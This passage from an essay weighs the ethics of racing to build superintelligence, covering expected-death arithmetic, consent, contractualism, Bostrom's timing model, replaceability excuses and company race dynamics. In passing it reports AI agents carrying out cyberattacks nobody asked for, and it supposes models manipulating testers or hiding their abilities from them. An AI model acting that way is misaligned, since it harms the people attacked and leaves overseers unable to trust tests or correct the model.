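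In Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence*, Torres tells a similar story about an imaginary neighbour, Tom, who does chemistry experiments in his apartment. Tom says his latest experiment might help to cure cancer but, by his own calculations, has a reasonable chance of blowing up the whole building. Torres calls the police, who take away his equipment. Even a cure for cancer, which is worth far more than five minutes, does not seem to entitle Tom to risk his neighbours' lives.

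Torres doubts that AGI will kill everyone, but argues that what the companies' leaders have said about the danger is alarming enough. If Tom sincerely believes his experiment may kill his neighbours and carries on, he is reckless even if his test tubes contain only salt water. But his neighbours were never in danger, and once the police had checked the tubes, they would have no reason to stop the experiment. The builders' beliefs therefore matter more for judging whether they are at fault than for deciding what governments should forbid.

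AI differs from the taxi ride in its stakes, its possible benefits and its unknown odds, and nobody has asked the people at risk. Häggström thinks all these differences call for more restraint. The lack of permission clearly does, and the unknown odds plausibly do, since nobody can calculate the risk from a new model the way the passenger calculates the risk of the jump. The case is less clear when the stakes and benefits are considered together. The risk from AI is to eight billion lives rather than four, but its benefits could also reach billions of people. Each passenger would be risking her life to save five minutes, while a person who risks hers on AI might gain decades if it cured most diseases. The driver's offer would seem less reckless if one of the passengers were having a heart attack and the hospital was across the canal.

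### Counting expected deaths

One way to judge a gamble is by its expected value, the average of its outcomes weighted by probability. An AI release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people would kill 8,000 on average, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But the calculation should also include lives saved. About 170,000 people die every day, so a release that brought forward the end of all disease and ageing by little more than an hour would save 8,000 lives, enough to offset the expected deaths.

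The test becomes unstable when it multiplies tiny chances by vast losses. Bostrom's conservative estimate is that 10^16 people could still live on Earth, and a one-in-a-million risk to that many is 10 billion expected deaths, more than the number of people alive. Estimates that include people in other galaxies, or minds running on computers, are so large that even a 1 in 10^30 risk can mean trillions of expected deaths. Taken literally, the test would then forbid crossing a street, which Häggström suspects has a greater than 1 in 10^30 chance of setting off a global catastrophe, given that a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war.

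Decision theorists disagree about how to handle such cases, so Häggström declines to condemn a one-in-a-million risk on this arithmetic alone. That does little to excuse the leading companies, because Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 per cent. A 10 per cent risk of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, not counting anyone unborn.

### A fixed limit

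Another approach is to set a maximum acceptable risk. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe she would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 0.02.

Häggström says Aaronson would accept this 2 per cent risk from continued AI development in the hope that AI would protect people from other dangers. Aaronson does express that hope, but he also cites curiosity and wonder as central reasons. His reasons matter because a 2 per cent risk to 8 billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths. A physicist may be willing to risk her own life to learn what came before the Big Bang, but it is much harder to see why she should be allowed to risk the lives of people who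 would rather watch their children grow up.

People can also agree on a limit without agreeing on whether AI exceeds it. Häggström does not reveal his own Faust parameter, but he puts the current risk well into double digits. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down* (2023), Aaronson wrote that he could as easily imagine GPT-5 saving the world as leading to everyone's death, and did not see why death was so much more likely. In *AI safety*, he conceded that a pause would be urgent if the alignment researchers' assumptions were right, but he did not yet share them.

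A fixed limit on risk also doesn't vary with the benefits. It would be strange to accept a 2 per cent risk for a slightly better chatbot but refuse a 3 per cent risk for an end to all disease. And if the limit applies to each model separately, the total risk from repeated releases can be much larger, as calculated earlier.

### Whether everyone would have to agree

Surgeons need a patient's informed consent, but this requirement is hard to extend to AI developers, who at first glance need everyone's. Häggström explains why, drawing on the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If every affected person had a veto, one objector could stop a dam or a power station, making large projects impossible. Without a veto, a project can go ahead against people's will, and Hansson thinks it is then wrong to speak of informed consent. He adds that asking for consent presents people with a finished proposal,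 when they should help work out the alternatives.

Häggström concludes that the companies need collective, democratic consent. That would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaign and voters were well informed about it, and he thinks neither condition is met. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes a similar demand from late 2025, when tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that it could be built safely.

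Even a well-run American election could not authorise a risk to the roughly 96 per cent of people who live elsewhere. Children cannot vote, though they have the most years to lose. Democracies do expose dissenters to deadly risks, for example by keeping nuclear weapons, but this is tolerable partly because the losing side can win the next election, and extinction would rule that out. AI companies also cannot treat their employees' willingness to take the risk as a substitute for a public vote because, as AI Frontiers points out, the moral beliefs of people inside these companies are far from representative.

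Aaronson answers the complaint about permission by asking who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power or the internet. The comparison is weak, because the inventors of the printing press did not think it might kill everyone. His other question, what right anyone would have to take AI away, is harder to answer. A woman dying of a disease that AI might soon cure has not agreed to wait. If neither haste nor delay has everyone's consent, we cannot choose between them on the basis of consent alone. But on the common view that endangering a stranger needs a stronger justification than failing to rescue one, the lack of consent counts more against haste.

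### What each person could reasonably reject

Contractualism requires that a risk be justifiable to each person, but it gives no one a veto. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* summarises it as the view that morality is about what we can justify to the people our actions affect. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Contractualists usually compare individual complaints instead of adding them up, so a million headaches do not outweigh one death.

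Contractualists disagree about when to assess a complaint. For example, aircraft occasionally crash into houses and kill people who never fly. Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects beforehand, when every householder faces only a minute risk, so they can accept air travel. Ex post contractualists look at what actually happens. A crash will eventually kill someone on the ground, and her complaint seems far stronger than any passenger's complaint about having to take the train. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the ex post view but accepts that it needs an answer to the objection that it seems to forbid many valuable activities.

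The ex ante view can favour launching AI at once, even when waiting would make it safer. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 per cent now and would be 10 per cent after another decade of research, and that success would end all death from disease and ageing. A ten-year-old will almost certainly survive the decade, so waiting raises her chance of living to enjoy the cure from 80 to about 90 per cent. For an 85-year-old with a one-in-four chance of surviving the decade, waiting lowers the chance of enjoying the cure from 80 to 22.5 per cent. Her complaint against waiting is much stronger than the child's complaint against launching now.

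The child can reply that a launch that went wrong would kill her, whereas a delay would leave the old woman to die of natural causes. The child would also lose nearly all of an ordinary life, which the old woman has already had. And the old woman's complaint is this strong only if AI would end ageing. If it would give her only three more years, her complaint is much weaker compared with the risk to the child.

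Looking at outcomes does not settle the matter either, because a child whom AI kills and a child who dies of leukaemia during a delay that postponed the cure both have as strong a complaint as anyone could have. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third view, on which only objective risk weakens a complaint, not mere ignorance. The result of a die roll is objectively uncertain before the die is thrown, but not once it has landed under a cup, even if nobody has looked. A trained AI may be more like the covered die, if its training has already determined whether it will turn on people. On this view, the victims' complaint would then keep its full force, even if the developer had good reason to think her system was safe. That seems a fair description of what they would have lost, but it would be little use to a developer who has to decide before anyone can find out what the training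 has determined.

Scanlon attaches great importance to precautions. In a passage quoted in *Risks and impositions*, he imagines people who have met a reasonable standard of care arguing that "they have done enough to protect others from harm". A motorist who maintains her brakes and keeps to the speed limit can say this. Anthropic could hardly say it about superintelligence while its head of alignment science says it has no plan for aligning one. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that compensation is also a common part of the justification for everyday risks. An airline's insurers can pay a victim's family, but nobody would be left to compensate after extinction.

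### Bostrom's case for going ahead

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that pessimists overlook the danger of doing nothing. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some pessimists do. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone dies if anyone builds it, and Bostrom replies that everyone also dies within a few decades if nobody does.

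His simplest model includes only the remaining years of life of people alive today, who have about 40 left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it at a risk x of immediate extinction would then raise life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

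These figures compare launching now with never launching, and hardly anyone proposes never. Bostrom observes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. He therefore goes on to work out how long people should wait if safety research steadily lowers the risk. In his basic model the best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

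where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 per cent and m₁ at about 0.07 per cent. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months.

But a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year is more than three times too high for the next few years. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75 per cent of the population a year. He gets 2.5 per cent by spreading 40 years of remaining life evenly, which assumes that children are as likely to die this year as old people. With 0.75 per cent in the formula, the best delay in the same example is about eleven years, or somewhat less because today's population will age during the delay. His finding that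 the best delays are usually short therefore depends heavily on this simplification.

The comparison with surgery also leaves out who decides. A heart patient chooses for himself, and his surgeon has normally done the operation before, whereas an AI developer would be choosing for eight billion people and doing something never done before. Bostrom does not claim to have shown that anyone should go ahead. In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct approach, or the one he would endorse all things considered.

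### How much risk wealth can justify

AI might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) calculates how much extinction risk that extra wealth would be worth. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ.

Suppose γ is 2 and today's average consumption in the United States counts as 1. Jones's formula then gives a person with consumption c a yearly utility, or wellbeing, of 7 − 1/c, with death counting as 0. Today's consumption gives a utility of 6, twice as much gives 6.5, and infinite consumption gives only 7. Someone choosing between today's standard of living and a gamble on infinite wealth should therefore accept a risk of death of at most one in seven. Ordinary economic growth would make people richer without the gamble, which cuts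 the limit to about 7 per cent.

Jones calculates the highest acceptable one-off risk for several cases. He assumes that the economy would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI and that 1 per cent of people would die each year.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
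| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking in the model in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and notes that economists mostly use values above 1. If γ is 2 or 3, greater wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because they lower the chance of dying, which extinction risk raises. In the model, a 10 to 25 per cent chance of extinction is too high to justify with money, but a doubling of life expectancy would justify it.

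The argument for accepting such a risk is therefore mostly about medicine, and Bostrom grants that it weakens if people can get the medicine some other way. If specialised AI or ordinary research produced effective treatments for ageing, he thinks people might reasonably wait as long as 50 years for a safer superintelligence, because most of them would still be alive to benefit.

### What a year's delay costs

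Suppose that a successful superintelligence would end all death, which is about as favourable to haste as an assumption can be. If people build it now at a risk p, a share 1 − p of those alive survive. If they wait a year, 0.75 per cent of them die of ordinary causes, and the rest then face a lower risk q. Waiting saves more of the people alive today if

0.9925 × (1 − q) > 1 − p.

The delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least 0.75 percentage points, or slightly less when the risk is high.

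| Risk if people build now | Risk after a year must be below | Share of the risk that research must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25% | 75% |
| 5% | 4.3% | 14% |
| 10% | 9.3% | 7% |
| 20% | 19.4% | 3% |

About 60 million people die during a year's delay. If only people alive today count and the risk is 20 per cent, the delay is justified if a year of research removes a thirtieth of the risk. At a risk of 1 per cent, the research has to remove three quarters. Below 0.75 per cent, even research that eliminated the risk would not justify another year's delay. If AI would prevent only half of all deaths, rather than all of them, the delay would cause roughly half as many deaths and a smaller reduction in risk would justify it.

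In the calculation, a death from cancer during the wait counts the same as a killing by the AI. Anyone who thinks killing is worse than failing to save should be willing to wait for even smaller reductions in risk. The calculation also obscures a conflict between generations, since waiting would do the most harm to the old and the sick, a drawback of caution that pessimists seldom mention. Bostrom argues that people who give extra weight to the worst off should therefore favour an earlier launch.

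### Whether waiting would make AI safer

A delay helps only if somebody uses it well. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have an AGI, when they can study the actual system and use it in the research. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build AGI quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

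This plan assumes that people can safely study a system they do not yet trust. Häggström points out that testers have to run a model to test it, and that a model skilled at manipulation could manipulate the testers. The plan also needs a developer with time to spare. Bostrom puts the leading company's lead at a few months, which would be too short for many of the pauses he recommends unless its rivals also stopped.

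Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Research might move to less careful countries or to the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI made a dangerous leap when the pause ended. A temporary ban might become permanent, or require a police apparatus that remained after it was no longer needed. Around 120 million people would die of ordinary causes during a two-year pause, and a badly designed one could also raise the risk, for example from 10 to 11 per cent.

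Most of these objections apply to particular kinds of pause, and some would hardly apply to a company that took longer over its own tests. Houlden's extension of Jones's economic model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, allows for a pause that makes AI safer, and a correction to its code in August 2025 revealed settings in which some delay is best. How fast research lowers the risk is unknown. But at a risk of 10 or 20 per cent, so little progress is needed to justify a year's delay that anyone who favours haste must believe another year of work would achieve almost nothing.

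### People who do not exist yet

Waiting looks much better to those who count future generations. In his 2003 paper on "astronomical waste", Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and showed that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. If humanity has 10 million years ahead of it, as Sagan assumed, a one-year delay would need to cut the risk by only one in 10 million to be worthwhile.

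Jones finds an apparent exception. Suppose the same number of people are born each year for ever, and AI doubles their lifespans. The total amount of human life doubles, so a utilitarian would accept a 50 per cent chance of extinction. But the calculation assumes that without AI now, lives will never get longer. If people could build the same AI more safely fifty years later, nearly all future generations would have their long lives anyway, and the reason for taking the gamble would disappear.

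Contractualists may give future people much less weight. Curran, in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that concern for the very far future conflicts with a plausible scepticism about adding up many people's claims. In an earlier version of the paper, Curran (2022) concludes that future people typically have only extremely weak claims to our help in preventing catastrophes. Someone who accepts this has to judge the gamble by its effects on people alive now. The table above already counts only those people, and it supports waiting at the levels of risk that many AI researchers report. The case for delay therefore does not depend on future generations, though counting them would strengthen it.

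### Who has to prove what

Since nobody knows the odds, much depends on who has to supply the evidence. Torres thinks companies must show that their systems are completely safe or stop building them, a standard that even a gas cooker could not meet. Häggström asks only that developers show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) also puts the burden of proof on those who would build AGI, and objects that debates about alignment take for granted that people should build it at all. It defends this burden by doubting whether general intelligence helps a species survive in the long run. Those doubts are interesting but not really needed to justify the burden, since we already expect drug companies to test medicines before selling them.

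Aaronson warns that such demands can do great harm. In the 1970s and 1980s, activists who were sure they were saving the world helped make nuclear power slow and expensive to build, and countries burned more fossil fuel instead. The warning is fair, because people notice an accident more readily than benefits they never received. But unlike extinction, a shortage of reactors can be fixed later.

At present, developers cannot meet even the more modest standard by testing alone. Häggström notes that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a system will meet, and that a capable system might hide its abilities from the testers. He calls testing largely circular, because the results are trustworthy only if the system is, and concludes that it is strictly speaking useless. That goes too far, since a failed test still reveals a danger. In one of Bostrom's models, tests that can barely distinguish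 a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one are still worth having, because they catch the clearly terrible systems.

The arithmetic of delay suggests a strict but not impossible standard. A developer would have to persuade independent reviewers either that the risk was below about 0.75 per cent, or that another year's work would reduce it too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. People who count future generations, or who think killing is worse than letting die, would want a stricter standard. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade is far above the first threshold. The second condition is no easier to meet, because researchers still have no adequate plan for aligning superintelligence and so have little basis for claiming that further research would barely help.

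## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

A researcher may accept that her company's next model is too dangerous to build and still think she does nothing wrong by working on it, because the company would build it without her. Hinton consoled himself with this excuse after leaving Google. According to The Next Web, Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Hubinger's statement in September 2026, said researchers at the leading companies see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Companies make a similar argument about their rivals.

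### One researcher's version

Spelled out, the researcher's argument is:

1. If she refuses the job, someone else will take it.
2. That person's work will be at least as dangerous as hers.
3. So her refusal would make nobody safer.
4. Taking a dangerous job is wrong only if refusing it would make somebody safer.
5. So she does no wrong by taking it.

Premise 4, the moral premise, is false as a general rule. A hired killer does wrong even if his client has another killer waiting. But the killer intends his victim to die, while the researcher hopes nobody will die and may expect her work to cure diseases. Whether refusing would have reduced the risk seems more relevant when people take that risk for a good purpose.

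Bernard Williams tested this kind of reasoning in 1973 with a story about a chemist. George has a doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague answers that the research will go on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man without such scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

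A utilitarian would tell George to accept, since his family would be better off and work on the weapons would go more slowly. Williams thought this ignored the special responsibility people have for what they do, as opposed to what they fail to stop others from doing. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the convictions he lives by. If he must set it aside whenever somebody else is ready to behave worse, other people's plans decide how he acts, and he loses what Williams called his integrity.

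George's integrity would be little comfort to people killed by the zealous chemist's weapons, and Williams did not think integrity always comes first. In a companion story, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but will free nineteen if a traveller called Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought Jim probably should. A researcher might be in Jim's position if she knew that joining would prevent a catastrophe. But Jim can see the captives and the guns, whereas in practice she would have to guess who else might take the job and how they would do it.

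George's case also fits AI companies less well than it seems to. The older chemist wants George because he will work without zeal. An AI company wants people who will improve its models, and a researcher who deliberately worked slowly might not keep her job. She could still argue for caution inside the company, but then she would be claiming that her presence makes a difference.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such excuses in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He separated the claim that someone else would do the same thing from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. To show that small contributions matter, he imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, to ease their consciences, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice any one bandit's theft, but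 the villagers all go just as hungry as before.

Glover's example of bandits stealing beans does not answer the argument that someone else will do it anyway. If another bandit would immediately take his place, the victims lose just as much when one bandit stays at home. Glover thought that refusing can have other effects, such as setting an example, which people who use this excuse tend to overlook. But he was unwilling to say that people should avoid doing wrong themselves however much others suffer as a result.

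### What one refusal changes

A researcher's marginal effect is the risk if she joins a project minus the risk if she refuses. Suppose 1,000 equally productive researchers are building a system with a 10 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected death toll is 800 million, or 800,000 per researcher if divided equally. If nobody would replace a researcher who refused, and each adds the same amount to the risk, one refusal would lower it from 10 to 9.99 per cent. Her marginal effect would then also be 800,000 expected deaths.

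Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do her work if she refused. If it is 90 per cent, her refusal lowers the risk only to 9.999 per cent, which leaves a marginal effect of 80,000 expected deaths. Full replaceability leaves none. More generally, if s is her replaceability and q is how dangerous the replacement's work would be compared with hers, her marginal effect is

800,000 × (1 − s × q).

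| Replaceability | Replacement's work | Expected deaths from her joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 800,000 |
| 90% | As dangerous as hers | 80,000 |
| 99% | As dangerous as hers | 8,000 |
| 100% | As dangerous as hers | 0 |
| 100% | 5% less dangerous | 40,000 |
| 100% | 20% more dangerous | −160,000 |

The last row is George's situation, where taking the job saves lives on average. The excuse works only if replaceability is almost complete or the replacement would be worse. At 99 per cent replaceability, which most people would treat as complete, the researcher still adds 8,000 expected deaths.

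She also has an interest in overestimating s. AI companies have offered leading researchers packages worth many millions of dollars, which would be odd if others could do the work equally well for less. If her replacement comes from a rival AI company, that company has a vacancy, and the field may still be one researcher short. If he comes from safety research, her refusal has drawn him away from that work, a loss the formula omits.

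The assumption that everyone contributes equally also matters. A few people have ideas that hundreds of others depend on, so their marginal effect may be far above average and most people's may be below it.

The example also assumes that a researcher's absence removes some of the risk, but it might only delay it. If 1,000 people need three years to build the system, losing one delays it by about a day. Suppose safety research lowers the risk by one percentage point a year. An extra day of that research would then prevent about 220,000 expected deaths, minus anyone AI would have saved by arriving a day earlier.

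Parfit rejected the equal-share method in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. A woman could be the fourth, or she could go elsewhere and save ten other people by herself. If she goes elsewhere, a bystander will take her place on the platform. The equal-share method credits her with saving 25 people if she joins the other three, so it implies that she should join them. But then the ten die, even though the miners would have been saved without her.

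The researcher's equal share of the harm, 800,000 deaths, is therefore a poor guide to whether she should take the job. However, Parfit thought that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, an idea close to complicity. He also warned against ignoring small chances when the stakes are high. If the researcher's refusal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping the whole project and would otherwise change nothing, her marginal effect is still 800,000 expected deaths.

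### The company's version

Even if nobody took the researcher's job, a rival company might do what hers no longer could. A company that thinks of itself as careful can argue that:

1. Someone will build superintelligence whatever this company does.
2. The risk is lower with a careful company among the leaders than with only careless ones.
3. So this company makes everyone safer by staying among the leaders.
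4. A company that makes everyone safer, on balance, does no wrong by building dangerous AI.

This is more ambitious than the researcher's excuse, because the company claims to reduce the risk rather than leave it unchanged.

Dario Amodei argued for the first premise in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", saying that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. In his view, the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if all companies in democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. In June he added a military argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing a country with powerful AI facing a rival three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen.

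In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends the second premise by arguing that the danger depends on how people build AI. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He says a careful company can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety methods to attract staff and customers. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

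He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits there is a tension, because leading gives a company more influence but also speeds up the field. He notes that a company can have some of this influence without leading, which weakens the case for trying to lead.

Suppose that without the careful company, its rivals would build superintelligence in ten years with a 15 per cent risk. The company's good example would cut the risk to 12 per cent, but the added competition would bring the date forward by three years. If each lost year of safety research adds half a percentage point, the risk is 13.5 per cent and the company has made everyone safer. If each lost year adds two points, the risk is 18 per cent and the world would have been better off without the company. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so a company cannot establish the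 second premise just by showing that it is more careful than its rivals.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters because even a careful company can lower the risk only so far if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence.

### Whether the technology is inevitable

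In January Amodei also made the stronger claim that powerful AI was probably inevitable once people invented the transistor, and perhaps once they learned to control fire. Häggström quotes a similar claim by Sam Altman from 2019, that "technology happens because it is possible", which echoes Oppenheimer's remark that scientists find deep things because it is possible to find them.

Laws, treaties and public disgust can hold back something that many people know how to do. Biologists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody has verifiably cloned a human. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. These examples are only partly encouraging, because there is far more money in AI than in human cloning, and even nine nuclear powers are dangerous.

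The timing of superintelligence and the care taken in building it also matter. A company that builds a dangerous system in 2028 cannot defend itself by pointing out that someone would have built one by 2060, because the extra decades might have been enough to make it safe.

Amodei's own policy proposals assume that people can influence when powerful AI arrives. He wants democracies to deny their adversaries advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and he credits existing export controls with much of America's lead over China. If such controls can hold back a country as large as China, building powerful AI requires more than knowing how to do it.

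By September, Amodei was asking companies to do much of what he had thought untenable in January. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) urges them to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for. He still opposes a halt and expects progress to seem fast even at the slower pace. But his change of mind suggests that whether the industry can slow down depends partly on whether its leaders are willing to try.

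### Whether careful newcomers sped up the race

DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. In the history that Häggström summarises, OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and then xAI distrusted OpenAI. Starting a new company made sense each time to people who thought the existing ones unsafe, but the result was four companies pursuing superintelligence instead of one.

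Some evidence suggests that competition made companies move faster, though nobody can observe how fast DeepMind would have moved alone. Hinton said in 2023 that Google had been careful about what it released until Microsoft added a chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, to its search engine. Google then hurried to respond.

Another episode supports the argument. Anthropic had a version of its chatbot Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. However, the founders of OpenAI had also set out to make AI safe.

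### Whether safety promises survived competition

Anthropic's record is a good test because the company made an unusually clear promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out the safeguards that increasingly capable models would need. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

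Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious measures that it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. It justifies the change with a version of the company argument, claiming that a careful company that paused alone would fall behind, leave its least cautious rivals to decide how fast AI advanced, and lose the ability to continue its own safety research.

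Anthropic also concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise because it expected keeping it to be too burdensome, before any rival had forced it to choose. Firstpost reported that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Whether Anthropic broke its word is less clear. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. At first the clause covered only extreme emergencies, but a later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. They add that Anthropic gave the impression that the policy was a binding promise and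 did not correct people who took it as one.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to maintain a promise it would not honour. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They mainly worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use its example to weaken their own commitments.

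Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that now have one. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards, including filters that block help with biological weapons, which it had introduced at reasonable cost. So far, the race to the top seems to have spread the less expensive precautions without preserving the promise to stop, which is the most expensive.

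### Whether rivals would carry on

When Anthropic dropped its promise, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were suggesting that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Events over the next few months gave some reason to doubt this. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the leaders of several of the largest AI companies had joined Amodei's call within two days of his September essay. In a passage quoted by Sloan, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns "to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established".

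A company gives up little by calling for everyone to slow down. Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the pause as a way to let safety measures keep up. The delay is for six weeks, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), and Amodei said he could extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic had no promise to pause in force by then, so it paused voluntarily, nine months after saying that it could not commit to doing so.

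This shows that a leading company can slow down a little without waiting for its rivals, but not that one could stop for two years. A delayed release also differs from a pause in training, since a company can keep improving a model it has not released. It is too early to tell whether the other companies will follow or take Anthropic's customers.

China is the usual example of a rival that would never stop. Häggström replies that Chinese leaders probably don't want to destroy the world any more than American leaders do. That is a good reason to seek an agreement, though leaders who don't believe in the danger may still go ahead. If every American company stopped advancing, Chinese companies would catch up within months. They might then advance more slowly, because they would no longer have a leader's results to learn from.

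### When everyone uses the argument

Suppose companies A and B each believe that its own superintelligence would carry a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and its rival's a 20 per cent risk. If both slow down, the risks halve and each has an even chance of finishing first. If both race, the chances are still even but the risks don't fall. If only one races, it is certain to finish first. A then estimates the total risk as follows.

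| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 7.5% | 20% |
| **A races** | 10% | 15% |

If A expects B to race, A should race too, because a 15 per cent risk is better than a 20 per cent risk. If A expects B to slow down, A should slow down. B reasons the same way. Two companies that care only about safety can therefore end up racing, at twice the risk, because neither trusts the other. Each correctly predicts that its rival will race, but the rival races only because it made the same prediction. Each also believes it is the safer company, and they cannot both be right.

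Money makes the problem harder. If finishing first is worth more to A than avoiding an extra 2.5 percentage points of risk, A will race even when it is sure that B will slow down. If the same is true of B, they are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Companies that care only about safety need evidence that their rivals have slowed down, whereas companies in a prisoner's dilemma need someone to change the rewards, for example by fining whoever races.

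Anthropic's policy contains promises suited to the case where trust is the problem. The company promises to delay a highly capable model as needed to make it safe if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if every competitor that will soon have such a model has strong safety measures and its own fall short. But if every company adopted these rules in a close race with weak safety measures, neither promise would apply to any of them, and each would be waiting for the others to improve.

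A company can also make its contribution look small by treating its rivals' risks as fixed. Anthropic calls this reasoning "marginal risk analysis", and its policy requires its board and an independent trust to approve any risk report that relies heavily on it. Suppose five companies together create a 10 per cent risk, which would fall only to 9.5 per cent if any one of them stopped. Each can truthfully say it adds half a percentage point. These contributions sum to 2.5 points, so no company counts the other three quarters of the risk, even though all of it would disappear if the five stopped together.

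### Why the leaders go ahead

Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", yet he and the heads of the other AI companies keep developing AI. Häggström, who admits that guessing at other people's psychology can be unfair, offers four explanations. The leaders may think that someone else will build superintelligence if they do not, or that humanity needs their company to build it first. Their companies may have a macho confidence that they will solve alignment in time. They also face short-term pressure from the market.

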